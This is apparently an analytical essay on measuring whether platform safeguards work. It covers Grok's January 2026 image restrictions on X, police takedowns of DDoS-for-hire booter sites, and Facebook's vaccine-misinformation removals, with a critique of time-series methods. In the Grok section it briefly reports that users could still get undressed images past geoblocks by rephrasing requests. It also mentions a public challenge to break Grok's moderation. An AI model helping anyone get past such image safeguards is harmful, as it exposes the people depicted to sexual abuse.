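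The paywall came early enough to have had an effect, but on its own it should have reduced the number of sexualized images, not necessarily their share. AI Forensics found that verified users, who pay, accounted for 22 percent of generations before 9 January and nearly all afterwards. Suppose 53 of every 100 images before the paywall showed people in minimal attire. If paying users asked for the same mix as everyone else, the paywall would leave 22 images, about 12 of them in minimal attire. The number of such images would fall by 78 percent, while their share would stay at 53 percent.

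The paywall could explain the lower share only if paying users had already been making different requests from free users. This is arithmetically possible. If the share was 10 percent among paying users and 65 percent among the rest, the average would be 53 percent, and removing the free users would bring it down to 10. A small piece of evidence against this is that the commentator Ashley St. Clair told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. AI Forensics could probably settle the question by using data it already has to calculate the December share for verified users alone.

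Paying users may also have changed their behaviour after 9 January. Nolan notes that X has their card details and could in theory identify them more easily, and by then several governments were investigating. If this made users more cautious, the share would have fallen even without a filter.

Still, the share is more informative than a raw count because it includes a comparison series, the other images people asked @Grok to make. There were 53 images in minimal attire for every 47 others in the first window, and fewer than 10 for every 90 in the second. Relative to the other images, they fell by about 90 percent or more. A general drop in traffic would not affect this figure if it reduced both kinds of image in the same proportion, but the end of a fad for undressing people would, because it would reduce only the images in minimal attire.

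Deletion could also have lowered the measured share. The Canadian regulator reports that the companies introduced sweeps to find and remove offending images at some point after the story broke. Bouchaud collected the December images on 2 January and found most of the offending content still online. If X was deleting images faster by mid-January, researchers would have missed some of them, and the measured share would have fallen even if @Grok made as many as before. Collecting posts within minutes of their appearance in both periods would address this problem.

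### A safeguard that answers a spike

xAI acted when abuse was at its worst, as developers tend to. An extreme count usually contains a temporary part that would have disappeared anyway, so a fall after the launch is likely even if the safeguard does nothing. (Regression to the mean creates the same problem in studies of moderated users.) ITS deals with this only if the history is long enough to show what normal looks like and how quickly earlier spikes faded.

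Before the paywall, @Grok posted about 35,000 images a day during a quiet period, then 489,000 a day during a nine-day surge. Suppose that it had posted 100,000 a day in the week after the paywall. That would be 389,000 a day fewer than during the surge, but 65,000 more than during the quiet period. A line fitted through the rising days would project further growth and so give an even larger reduction. There is no basis in the series itself for choosing among these counterfactuals.

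The quiet period is a poor baseline because its nine days, which began on 22 December, include Christmas, the launch of the edit button and possibly the start of the surge. CCDH's total, counted from 29 December, is about 200,000 images higher than Tweet Binder's, counted from 31 December. If the two totals are comparable, @Grok was already posting roughly 100,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December, before Musk's bikini picture.

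By the second week of January, nearly every other influence was also reducing abuse. The novelty was wearing off. Press coverage, which may have spread the craze at first, now came with investigations and threats of prosecution. Two countries had blocked the service. Musk's public question on 14 January about whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation pushed the other way, but it came too late to affect the second sample much. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore probably overstate the effect of any one measure. The overstatement is worse when several measures arrive within days of each other, because each would be credited with their combined effect.

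Earlier fads could provide a better counterfactual than any line fitted to the surge. Users of @Grok have presumably taken up and dropped other kinds of edit that nobody restricted. A researcher could measure how quickly a dozen of these fads faded from their peaks and use the results as placebo tests. The tests would indicate whether a fall of 90 percent in under a week is common or unheard of among such fads.

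### Images made away from the @Grok account

Neither the paywall nor the 14 January restriction applied to Grok's own site and app. In late January, Conger and colleagues found that people could still generate sexual content there in private. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity and was far more explicit than what @Grok had posted on X. These findings show that the tool would still make such images, but not how many people used it or how many of them had come from X. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had no reliable way to estimate the number of harmful images made in Standalone Grok.

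The counts can even miss images that end up on X. A free user who met the paywall could make a picture on the standalone site and post it from their own account, and a count of @Grok's posts would leave it out. The fall that AI Forensics measured is therefore at best the total effect on one account. The total effect on X may be smaller, and the total effect on Grok as a whole smaller again. Some displacement into private use would still be an improvement for the people depicted, because much of the harm came from @Grok publishing the images beneath those people's posts.

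Oh's data could have served as a baseline for measuring whether users moved to other companies' tools. On the day she analysed, the five other leading sites for sexualized deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour, against 6,700 from @Grok. If 5 percent of @Grok's sexualized output had moved to those sites, they would have gained 335 images an hour. That would have nearly doubled their combined output if 79 is the average for each site, and increased it by a larger factor if 79 is the average for all five together. Repeating the count in late January could have detected a shift of that size, but not a move to apps that keep their images private.

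### What a better study could have used

Both the requests to @Grok on X and its replies are public. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the account, and *Grok’d*, by the investigative research group CIR, examined about 1,600 requests from a single hour on 7 January. A researcher who collected requests every day could separately measure how many people asked for a sexualized edit and how often @Grok complied, which a count of images combines. This would help distinguish fading novelty, which reduces requests, from a filter, which reduces compliance. The separation would be imperfect, because people stop asking once they expect a refusal, and those who continue may change their wording. But a sudden fall in compliance with near-identical requests would be strong evidence of a filter and would show the day it started. CIR found similar or repeated language in more than half of the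 requests it collected, so there were plenty of near-identical requests to follow.

The paywall also left a comparison group, because it applied only to free users. If sexualized requests from accounts that were already paying before 9 January had fallen by half over the next four days, the paywall could not have directly caused the drop, and it would be reasonable to assume that free users would have lost interest at a similar rate without the paywall. The comparison would have to exclude people who subscribed to keep using the tool, and it would be useless once a hidden filter reached the paying users.

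Other image tools are of limited use as comparisons. CIR notes that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana were far less visibly abused, and takes this as a sign that basic safeguards work. That may be right, but abuse of those tools would have been less visible anyway, because neither had an account that posted undressed pictures underneath strangers' photographs. They also wouldn't work as donors for a synthetic control, because they did not go through the craze and so provide no evidence of how it would have ended without the limits.

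Comparing countries with and without geoblocking is more promising, but it would answer a narrower question. The ban on edits by @Grok applied everywhere, so the comparison would cancel out its effect and leave only the additional effect of the geoblock. Much of that would be in Grok on X, where outsiders can't see the images. The geoblock also didn't always work. In tests by The Verge, reported by TechSpot, people in the UK could still undress images of real women through X's apps and websites, often after rephrasing a request. Researchers would also struggle to assign posts to countries. CIR, for example, could find no location for four of the twenty most prolific accounts in its sample. The full blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia created a bigger difference between countries, and comparing those two with their neighbours might have shown whether interest in other undressing tools rose there.

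xAI has the best data, including the refused requests and the dates on which each filter went live. Regulators have so far got little from it that the public can use. In June 2026 the Canadian regulator acknowledged that the companies had deployed a layered set of safeguards but found that they had not demonstrated its effectiveness. The companies committed to quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence on that point, according to the accompanying release, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that Ofcom planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March. Without the same tests from early January, however, these can't give the direct effect of the January changes.

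Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content in October, when the case was still open (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January and had not decided it by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, called it a test of whether Europe enforces its existing rules. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia alleges X's January statements about its safeguards were misleading and users could still make the images through the standalone app and site. xAI, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it tests and adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

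### What the size and speed of the change support

The sexualized share seems to have been high right up to the paywall. Oh put it at 85 percent around 5–6 January, and CCDH's 65 percent covers the period to 8 January. Both used broader definitions than AI Forensics did, so the three figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, the share in minimal attire was very likely well above 10 percent on 8 January, and by 13–14 January it was below 10 percent. A craze can fade quickly, but this one would have had to lose most of its popularity, relative to other requests to @Grok, in the same five days that the company was changing the product. The company's measures together seem more likely than not to have caused most of the fall on the @Grok account. The evidence is not enough to separate the effects of the paywall, an unannounced filter and faster deletion.

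The share of images that the paywall removed can be estimated without forecasting the craze. Free users had generated 78 percent of @Grok's images, and from 9 January the account stopped generating images for them. If free users would otherwise have kept roughly that share, the paywall removed up to about three quarters of that week's images, less any that new subscribers added. A news report of 9 January, carried by LexisNexis (2026), already noted a visible drop in explicit deepfakes from Grok. The number of images removed depends on how long the craze would have lasted, which nobody measured.

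## Police takedowns of DDoS-for-hire sites, 2022 and 2023

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters are websites that sell such attacks for around $20 a month, often to gamers who want to knock an opponent offline.

When police seize a booter, all its customers lose access at once, so an evaluator faces the same problem as with a safeguard deployed to every user simultaneously. The data are much better than for Grok, because researchers have years of weekly attack counts from several sources. Most of these sources count attacks regardless of which booter sold them, so attacks by customers who move to a rival are still included, and the estimate is close to a net effect.

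On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters (DDoS-for-hire sites), about half of all those operating. It picked the most active ones using the attack counts that booters publish about themselves, according to *Evidence based policing (of booters)* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2022). A second wave in May 2023 took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had lost a domain in the first. Police also arrested several operators, and Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that showed a warning to people who registered. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), the main evaluation, can't separate the effect of the seizures from that of these other measures, so its estimates are for the campaign as a whole.

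### Four counts of attacks and one model

Vu and colleagues use four datasets that run from July 2021 to June 2023. Two come from Hopscotch and AmpPot, networks of honeypots, which are decoy servers that look exploitable and log attackers' attempts to use them. The third contains alerts that the security company Netscout collects from its customers' networks. The fourth contains the attack counts on booters' own websites, which the researchers visited every Monday. The counts differ greatly between sources. Before the first wave, Hopscotch logged about 45,000 attacks a week, while the booters reported 55 million. The percentage changes are still comparable if each source records a steady share of attacks.

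For each dataset they fit a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that fluctuate more than the simplest count model allows. It is an ITS model on a logarithmic scale, and its main terms are:

log(expected attacks in week t) = a + b·t + month term + c1·W1_t + c2·W2_t + c3·X_t

The trend b·t and the month terms describe what would have happened without the takedowns. W1_t is 1 during a window of several weeks after the first wave and 0 otherwise, and W2_t does the same for a window after the second wave. X_t marks Christmas 2021, the same season a year before the first wave, when police seized nothing. The standard ITS model treats the jump at launch as permanent, but in this model the effect ends when the window closes. A coefficient c corresponds to a proportional change of e^c − 1. The first-wave coefficient for Hopscotch is −0.4991, which gives e^−0.4991 − 1 = −0.393, a fall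 of 39 percent.

| Dataset | First wave, December 2022 | Christmas 2021, no seizures | Second wave, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (UDP) | −39% (−62 to −3) | −37% (−58 to −4) | +27% (−27 to +121) |
| AmpPot (UDP) | −43% (−63 to −13) | +24% (−14 to +79) | −33% (−58 to +9) |
| Netscout, UDP | −16% (−26 to −4) | −18% (−26 to −8) | +3% (−10 to +17) |
| Netscout, TCP | −1% (−8 to +6) | −20% (−26 to −15) | +3% (−4 to +11) |
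| Self-reported, all types | −13% (−20 to −5) | −9% (−18 to +1) | 0% (−9 to +9) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. UDP and TCP are two ways of sending data over the internet, and UDP attacks are the most typical of booters.

In the first wave, the UDP and self-reported counts all fell significantly. Attackers may avoid honeypots, and Netscout receives only alerts of medium or higher severity, which a short booter attack may not trigger. The self-reported counts became less trustworthy once it was public that the FBI had used them to choose targets, because booter operators then had a reason to understate their numbers. But these different weaknesses are unlikely to have produced a fall in all four datasets at the same time, so the agreement is good evidence that attacks fell. It is not evidence about the cause, because Christmas could also have lowered all four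 counts.

Vu and colleagues report that the second wave of takedowns had minimal impact. The Netscout and self-reported figures support this, since they rule out falls of more than about a tenth. The honeypot data are too noisy to add much. AmpPot's estimate is a fall of a third, with an interval from a fall of more than half to a small rise.

### A Christmas without seizures

John Kristoff, a Netscout analyst and co-author of the study, had described the first look at the company's data in APNIC's *Global DDoS-for-hire takedown* (2023). Attacks on a large US broadband provider and a large European hosting company dropped almost exactly when the FBI acted and stayed lower on average through January. The analysts were tempted to call this incontrovertible, but downgraded their conclusion to a "probable" decrease after finding that attacks had also declined in the same weeks a year earlier,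 part of a seasonal pattern that went back many years.

The regression uses Christmas 2021, when no takedown took place, as a placebo date. In the Hopscotch data, it estimates a 37 percent fall for that date, almost as large as the 39 percent fall for the real takedown. In Netscout's UDP data, the estimated fall is slightly larger for the placebo date than for the real takedown. AmpPot and the self-reported counts show no significant fall.

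Much of any ordinary Christmas dip ends up in the window coefficients, although the month terms should have removed it. The data contain only two Christmases and the model gives each its own window, so the December and January terms are estimated mostly from the few weeks outside those windows. Subtracting the 2021 coefficient from the 2022 one roughly removes the dip. For Hopscotch that leaves −0.4991 + 0.4587 = −0.04, a fall of 4 percent. The same subtraction gives −4 percent for the self-reported counts, +2 percent for Netscout's UDP attacks and −54 percent for AmpPot. These differences are even less certain than the figures behind them. If the errors in the two Hopscotch coefficients are independent, the Hopscotch difference is compatible with anything from a halving to a rise of more than half.

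Vu and colleagues therefore describe the first-wave estimate as a combined "upper bound", because it includes everything that lowered attacks in those weeks and the takedown's share may be smaller. This is right if the holidays lowered attacks in 2022, but if they raised attacks, the takedown's effect was larger than the estimate. A rise is plausible, because police time these operations for December expecting more attacks over the holidays, and AmpPot's figure for Christmas 2021 is positive.

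The suddenness of the fall is the best argument against a purely seasonal explanation. Kristoff found that one common type of UDP attack dropped abruptly in mid-December 2022, while the decline in 2021 was gradual. Seasonal changes rarely cause a sudden drop on the day of a police operation. The regression doesn't use this evidence, because a window coefficient measures only the average level over several weeks. Netscout's records go back many years, so analysts could look for equally abrupt drops in mid-December of each earlier year without a takedown. Finding none in, say, eight years would be much stronger evidence than a comparison with one Christmas without a takedown.

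### UDP attacks compared with TCP attacks

In the UDP attacks that booters typically sell, the attacker sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender. The servers then send much larger replies to the victim. Booters also sell TCP attacks, but these are less characteristic of booters, so they can serve as a comparison series within Netscout's data, with the same customers, alert rules and holidays.

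After the first wave, UDP attacks fell by 16 percent and TCP attacks by 1 percent, according to the model, so UDP attacks fell by 15 percent relative to TCP. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 35. In the raw counts, UDP attacks fell from roughly 100,000 a week to 70,000 and TCP attacks from 300,000 to 240,000, a 12.5 percent fall in UDP relative to TCP. At Christmas 2021, the two types fell almost equally. This comparison is stronger evidence that the takedowns caused the fall than the significance of the UDP coefficient alone, because a holiday that reduces both types in the same proportion does not change the ratio between them.

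Displacement could still distort the comparison. If customers who could no longer buy UDP attacks switched to TCP attacks, the takedown raised the TCP count used for comparison, just as misuse that moves to a rival raises a synthetic control. The possible error is limited here because Netscout records three times as many TCP attacks as UDP attacks. If every lost UDP attack became a TCP attack, the total number of attacks would not have changed, and the 15 percent relative fall would correspond to a true fall of about 12 percent in UDP attacks and a rise of about 4 percent in TCP attacks.

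### The sites came back, and so did the attacks

Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Most changed only the ending of their web address. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 returned, in a median of 42 hours. But visits to the revived sites stayed 80 to 90 percent below the seized sites' traffic before the December 2022 seizures.

Yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, and in Hopscotch it rose above its old level. Web visits roughly measure the total effect on the seized services, which was large and persistent, so a researcher with only the web traffic would have called the operation a lasting success. Attack counts are closer to the net effect, which was smaller and brief.

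Vu and colleagues could partly trace where the demand went. Police redirected the seized domains to a warning page that the researchers hosted. A quarter of the 653,107 internet addresses that visited the page arrived through more than one seized domain, so their users had evidently tried several booters. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, survived both waves but grew no faster than before. The recovery in self-reported attacks came from smaller booters setting up. Some customers may also have turned to new attack methods.

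If part of the fall in attacks was a Christmas dip, part of the recovery was the end of the holidays, so the six weeks may not be just the time attackers needed to adapt. The quick return of the sites shows that operators did adapt, and this probably contributed to the rebound. How much it contributed is uncertain, as is how much of the fall was due to the takedown.

### The length of the window

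When an effect fades, its estimated average size depends on how many weeks the analyst includes. Suppose a takedown cuts attacks by 40 percent in the first two weeks, 30 percent in the next two, 10 percent in the two after that, and then not at all. The average effect is −40 percent over two weeks, −27 percent over six weeks, and −13 percent over twelve weeks. All three averages are correct, but the number of attacks prevented is a more stable measure because it stops growing once the effect ends. Here, the takedown prevents 1.6 weeks' worth of attacks whether the window is six weeks or twelve.

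Vu and colleagues chose each window partly by trying different start dates, end dates and durations and checking the model's fit. Some flexibility is reasonable because nobody knows beforehand how fast booters will recover, but a window drawn around the lowest stretch of a noisy series will show a fall even if the takedown did nothing, and the standard p-values are valid only if the analyst fixed the window in advance. The Hopscotch result is the most vulnerable to this problem because its interval ends at −3 percent, close to zero. An evaluator who can't fix the window in advance could report the estimate for every window from two to twelve weeks, and run the same search for the best-fitting window on the placebo Christmas.

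### The takedown of 2018

The FBI had seized 15 domains in a smaller operation on 19 December 2018. Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, used the same kind of model and estimated that attacks were 32 percent lower for ten weeks. They relied even more heavily on the data to choose their windows, adding one wherever the series dropped significantly below the model. They found five such periods between June 2016 and April 2019, then matched these to known events. Their timeline lists about a dozen police actions, court cases and similar events in those years, so some matches could be coincidences, and they are cautious about cause and effect. Seasonality is also a problem, because each of the three Christmases in the data falls inside one of the five windows, leaving no ordinary Christmas for comparison.

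The differences between countries are more persuasive. Attacks on US targets fell by 49 percent after the 2018 operation, while attacks on French targets fell by only 1 percent. Collier and colleagues suggest that France's large market of French-language booters protected it from the effects of such operations. France also has Christmas holidays, so the season alone does not easily explain the difference.

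They also studied a measure that did leave a comparison group. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. The US could serve as a comparison only because the NCA limited the adverts to the UK. On an index that starts at 100 for both countries, the slope of attacks on the UK fell from 3.2 during 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the slope for the US rose from 5.3 to 6.8. A cause common to both countries would not explain why only the UK series flattened, but something else specific to the UK might.

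*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the 2018 takedown with traffic data from two internet providers and an exchange point where networks connect. It compared traffic before and after the takedown, using windows of 30 and 40 days on each side. Traffic to the servers that attackers exploit fell sharply for several types of attack, but neither the traffic hitting victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly. Collier and colleagues point out that this comparison does not account for seasonal variation.

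The studies also measured different things, which may matter as much. Honeypots imitate the exploitable servers, so they record the requests attackers send. Kopp and colleagues also found a decline at that stage. Their count of victims included only attacks above one gigabit per second, so it could have missed a fall in small attacks. Even so, their result is a reason not to treat a fall in honeypot counts as an equal fall in harm.

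### Later waves of Operation PowerOFF

The international campaign, Operation PowerOFF, has continued, but its later waves seem to have been evaluated less thoroughly than the first two. NETSCOUT's *DDoS* reports that attacks fell briefly after police seized 27 booters in December 2024, then rebounded by 81 percent. It finds no measurable long-term reduction from such takedowns. Vercara's *Infrastructure Trends and Traffic Insights* reports 36 percent fewer attacks in December 2024 than in November and calls the police operation the likely cause, but comparing the two months can't separate the effect of the takedown from that of Christmas.

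DigiCert's *2025 DDoS Biannual Report* shows a still larger fall, with 84 percent fewer attacks recorded in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. DigiCert partly credits police action, but it had also adjusted its thresholds to produce fewer nuisance alerts. Without a count under the old thresholds, nobody can tell how much of the fall is real.

In April 2026, police in 21 countries took down 53 domains and sent more than 75,000 warnings to users, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF*. April is a better month for an evaluation than December, though the model would still need a term for Easter and the school holidays. The US Justice Department seized the booter NightmareStresser in September 2026. It had already seized another of the service's domains in 2022, according to *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026).

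## Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation, 2020 to 2022

In late 2020 Facebook began deleting vaccine misinformation for all its users at once. Outside researchers had to estimate the effect from a fixed list of public pages and groups, which gave them a narrower view than researchers who counted booter attacks had.

Facebook introduced the removals in steps. On 18 November 2020 it took down Stop Mandatory Vaccination, a page with over 360,000 members, after its administrator endorsed the QAnon conspiracy theory. On 3 December it announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and on 8 February 2021 it extended the ban to vaccine misinformation in general. Lopez Bernal and colleagues consider ITS best suited to interventions introduced over a clearly defined period, and Facebook's removals had no such period. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy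 of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, chose 15 November 2020, three days before the first step, as their reference date. They report that other dates between August 2020 and February 2021 explained the data no better.

Their data came from CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool that gave researchers access to public posts. A search on the reference date found 216 pages that mainly discussed vaccines (114 antivaccine, 102 provaccine) and 100 groups (92 antivaccine, 8 provaccine). Only administrators can post on a page, while any member can post in a group. The researchers downloaded the previous year's posts that day, before the new removals could affect them, and followed the same pages and groups until 28 February 2022. They counted weekly posts and engagement, which is the sum of shares, comments, likes and other reactions.

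To estimate what would have happened without the removals, the researchers fitted an ARIMA model to the logarithms of the weekly counts. This type of model forecasts a series from its own recent values and forecast errors. They simulated 1,000 continuations of each series and compared the average with what actually happened. They then compared the antivaccine result with the provaccine one, which makes the design a comparative interrupted time series (ITS).

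| Outcome | Antivaccine, relative to projection | Provaccine, relative to projection | Antivaccine change ÷ provaccine change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts, pages | 0.49 (0.45–0.53) | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) | 0.68 (0.61–0.76) |
| Engagement, pages | 0.73 (0.28–1.90) | 0.78 (0.69–0.88) | 0.94 (0.36–2.45) |
| Posts, groups | 0.32 (0.27–0.38) | 1.15 (0.92–1.45) | 0.28 (0.21–0.37) |
| Engagement, groups | 1.33 (1.05–1.69) | 1.09 (0.97–1.23) | 1.22 (0.94–1.56) |

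A value of 1 means the outcome matched the projection, and the ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. There were far fewer antivaccine posts than projected, but engagement with them was not far below the projection. Groups had about a third as many antivaccine posts as projected and a third more engagement with them, so the average post drew about four times as much engagement as projected (1.33 / 0.32).

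### Removed content and exposure

Counts of removed content and exposure can differ this much because a few posts attract most of the audience. Suppose 900 posts get 10 views each and another 100 get 1,000 each. Deleting the 900 cuts the number of posts by 90 percent but views by only 8 percent.

By August 2021, Meta, Facebook's parent company, had announced more than 20 million removals of COVID-19 and vaccine misinformation, without saying how many concerned vaccines. That total also rises when people post more misinformation, so it doesn't measure whether users saw less of it. The D.C. Attorney General's office (2024) obtained about 20 internal Meta studies, some of which used data on views. In one segment of US users, 111 accounts, or 0.016 percent of authors, produced half of the vaccine-hesitant content that people viewed. Meta's researchers also called such content "rampant" in comments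 under posts about vaccines. Much of this content broke no rule, because it discouraged vaccination without making a claim that Meta classed as false. Meta says that the studies were meant for staff who understood their limits, and that the released excerpts may lack context.

Engagement is a closer measure of exposure than a count of posts, and Facebook uses it to decide which posts to show. It is still a proxy, because it includes comments from people arguing against a post and excludes everyone who read the post without reacting. It also excludes engagement with a post that Facebook deleted before the researchers' next download.

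### How far the projection can be trusted

The interval for engagement on antivaccine pages runs from 0.28, which would mean the policy prevented 72 percent of engagement, to 1.90, which would mean engagement nearly doubled. The estimate therefore does not show that the policy had no effect on pages. Vox's *How Covid misinformation stayed one step ahead of Facebook* (2023) quotes Broniatowski as saying that the lack of change in engagement shows people want this material. The page data are too imprecise to support that conclusion, though it may well be true.

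Such a wide interval is normal for a long forecast of a series that drifts randomly. If each week's level equals the previous week's plus a random step with standard deviation s, the average over the next k weeks has a standard deviation of roughly s × √(k/3). The study projects 67 weeks from 52 weeks of history, which gives 4.7 × s. An s of about 10 percent would be enough to produce the published interval.

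The intervals for posts are much narrower, probably because posts in the fitted model vary little around a predictable path. But the simulations hold the fitted model fixed, so the intervals don't account for error in its trend. If the projected growth is too high by one percentage point a week, the average projection over 67 weeks is about 40 percent too high.

If the published totals are right, posting hardly fell below its earlier level, and most of the estimated reduction is a shortfall from the continued growth that the model projected. Antivaccine pages carried 86,893 posts in the year before the reference date, about 1,660 a week, and 110,093 in the 67 weeks after it, about 1,640 a week. In antivaccine groups, the weekly average rose from about 3,110 to 3,450. The study's ratios need not match these figures because it averages logarithms of posts per page or group. The later totals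 may also count some posts from more than one download.

That growth might not have continued, because the year used to fit the model includes the start of the pandemic. An even bigger change came just weeks after the reference date, when the vaccines arrived in December 2020. No model fitted to earlier data could have predicted how much interest they would attract. If the launch alone would have doubled engagement in antivaccine groups, the observed ratio of 1.33 would mean the policy cut engagement by a third.

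### A comparison series under the same policy

The provaccine series is there to absorb news that affects both camps. However, posts on provaccine pages also fell, to 0.72 of their projection, so either the policy affected them too or something else lowered both series. The estimate depends on which it was:

antivaccine posts: 0.49 = common shock × policy effect on antivaccine posts

provaccine posts: 0.72 = common shock × policy effect on provaccine posts

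Dividing the first line by the second removes the common shock and leaves 0.68, the ratio of the two policy effects. If the policy did not affect provaccine pages, it cut antivaccine posts by 32 percent. If there was no common shock, the policy cut antivaccine posts by 51 percent and provaccine posts by 28 percent, so dividing understates the intended effect and hides the cut in provaccine posts. The true effect could also lie outside this range. If the vaccine launch would have raised posting on both sides by a quarter, the policy cut antivaccine posts by 61 percent and provaccine posts by 42 percent.

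Broniatowski and colleagues conclude that Facebook also removed provaccine content. By the end of the study, 12 of the 102 provaccine pages were gone, compared with 37 of the 114 antivaccine pages. Unless those 12 were unusually active, their loss explains less than half of the 28 percent shortfall. Facebook may have deleted individual posts on the other pages, or both projections may have been too high. The second explanation is plausible because the published totals for provaccine pages rose from about 610 posts a week to 1,010. If both projections were too high by the same proportion, dividing would be the right correction.

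The comparison for groups is weaker still, because it rests on eight provaccine groups, three of which disappeared. An earlier preprint, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Facebook's Vaccine Misinformation Content Removal Policies* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022), reports a second search in July 2021 that found 70 provaccine groups, 67 of them not in the original sample. The new groups carried 220,012 posts in six months, compared with 2,718 in the original ones. Many of them helped people find vaccination appointments, and their popularity declined once vaccines were easy to get, while activity in antivaccine groups kept growing. The vaccine launch evidently affected the two camps in different ways and at different times, so subtracting one camp's activity from the other's can't remove the launch's effect.

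Broniatowski and colleagues forecast each series separately and then compared the results, treating the two forecast errors as independent, so even a good comparison series would have helped less than it could have. Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026) note in *Are We in Control?* that analysts generally prefer to put both series into one model. In their simulations, an interrupted time series analysis of the difference between the series was among the most robust options. For Facebook, this would mean modelling the weekly ratio of antivaccine to provaccine engagement. News that moved both would cancel out each week, which might narrow the interval of 0.36 to 2.45. Changing the model would not fix the comparison, however, if the policy also affected provaccine engagement.

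### How antivaccine users may have adapted

Broniatowski and colleagues attribute the persistent engagement to Facebook's design, which gives people several routes to the same material. Page administrators link to one another's pages, so followers of a deleted page can find another. When Facebook deletes one post, copies survive because groups share identical links almost simultaneously. Reactions push the remaining posts up in users' news feeds.

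The evidence for replacement groups is the most direct. Compared with the projection, the odds that a pair of links was shared within 33 seconds of each other fell by 59 percent, and the network of coordinating antivaccine pages and groups broke apart. New groups then reconnected it. In the preprint, Broniatowski and colleagues found that 5 of 15 new antivaccine groups coordinated directly with a group that predated the policy, and 13 were connected to the wider antivaccine network. None of the 25 new provaccine groups and pages was connected to an older one. This shows that people rebuilt the connections between antivaccine groups, but not how many users followed those connections.

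Links to the video sites BitChute and Rumble and the social network Gab roughly tripled, a sign of possible displacement to other sites. Facebook's policy may not have caused this, because YouTube had begun removing COVID-19 misinformation on 14 October 2020, a month before the reference date. People may have needed somewhere else to host their videos.

The evidence from reactions is weaker. Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking in September 2020, and the share of angry reactions in antivaccine venues then fell while the share of other reactions rose. Broniatowski and colleagues interpret this as users working around the change. But the newspaper report they cite for the change appeared in October 2021, so most users could hardly have been responding to the change deliberately before then.

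They also built a simulation, which matched the later data best when removals shifted demand to the remaining pages and groups. In the version described with the preprint, extra demand can come only from removals, so the simulation could not represent a surge of interest caused by the vaccine launch, which could have produced the same pattern.

Some activity also stayed on Facebook but no longer appeared in the researchers' data. Five antivaccine groups switched from public to private, which lowers the recorded count even if their members post as much as before. Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory told Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers find evidence Facebook policy to prevent vaccine misinformation*, that antivaccine discussion had been moving into general right-wing groups, which a sample of vaccine-focused venues would not include. The estimates therefore describe the total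 effect on the sampled venues, and the effect on Facebook as a whole could be smaller.

### Two other estimates

The preprint had used 8 February 2021 as the start date and followed the pages for six months. Posts on antivaccine pages dropped to 29 percent of their earlier level and engagement to 23 percent. The analysis shows only faster growth in both, although the abstract reports that they recovered within the six months. The projected time to full recovery was 121 weeks for posts and 49 weeks for engagement, well beyond the 26 weeks of data.

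Engagement on provaccine pages had dropped almost as far, to 30 percent of its projection. Relative to those pages, antivaccine engagement fell by only about a quarter (0.23 / 0.30 = 0.77). In the 2023 study, which used an earlier start date, a longer period and a different model, antivaccine engagement was 73 percent of its projection instead of 23 percent. The large gap between these estimates, which come from largely the same team, is a better guide to the uncertainty than either study's confidence interval.

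Gu, Dor and colleagues evaluated a milder policy in *The impact of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policy on user endorsements* (2022). From 7 March 2019, Facebook ranked antivaccine pages lower, rejected advertisements containing vaccine misinformation and displayed banners linking to health authorities, but did not remove posts. Using 106 antivaccine and 66 provaccine pages, they estimate that likes per antivaccine post fell by about 23, from an average of 64 before the policy. Adjusted for audience size, the fall was 0.74 likes per 1,000 subscribers.

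The paper reports no effect on provaccine pages, but the adjusted estimate for them, a fall of 0.70, is almost the same as the one for antivaccine pages. It falls short of statistical significance only because it is less precise. Subtracting it from the antivaccine estimate leaves a fall of 0.04, with a margin of error of about 1.6 in either direction if the two errors are independent. Without the adjustment, likes on provaccine posts fell by 52, which is significant. The comparison therefore does not support the claim that the policy reduced endorsements of antivaccine posts in particular.

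The estimate of 23 likes also applies to a single day. Gu and colleagues use the form of the ITS equation that Lopez Bernal and colleagues later corrected, so the effect on day t of the data is 153.2 − 0.838 × t. They evaluate it at day 210, about three weeks after the policy began. For the last day, the same formula gives a loss of 176 likes per post, although the average post after the policy got only 66. A straight line evidently fits badly over the whole six months. The data also exclude pages that had disappeared by November 2020, when the researchers collected the posts, and these may have included some of the worst offenders.

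### Checking the results from outside

Meta does not appear to have published a reply to the 2023 study. Its records of views, deleted posts and activity in private groups could settle several of the open questions. Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech, commenting on the preprint, told Hendrix that without platform data it is hard to tell how much activity moved to private groups or other channels.

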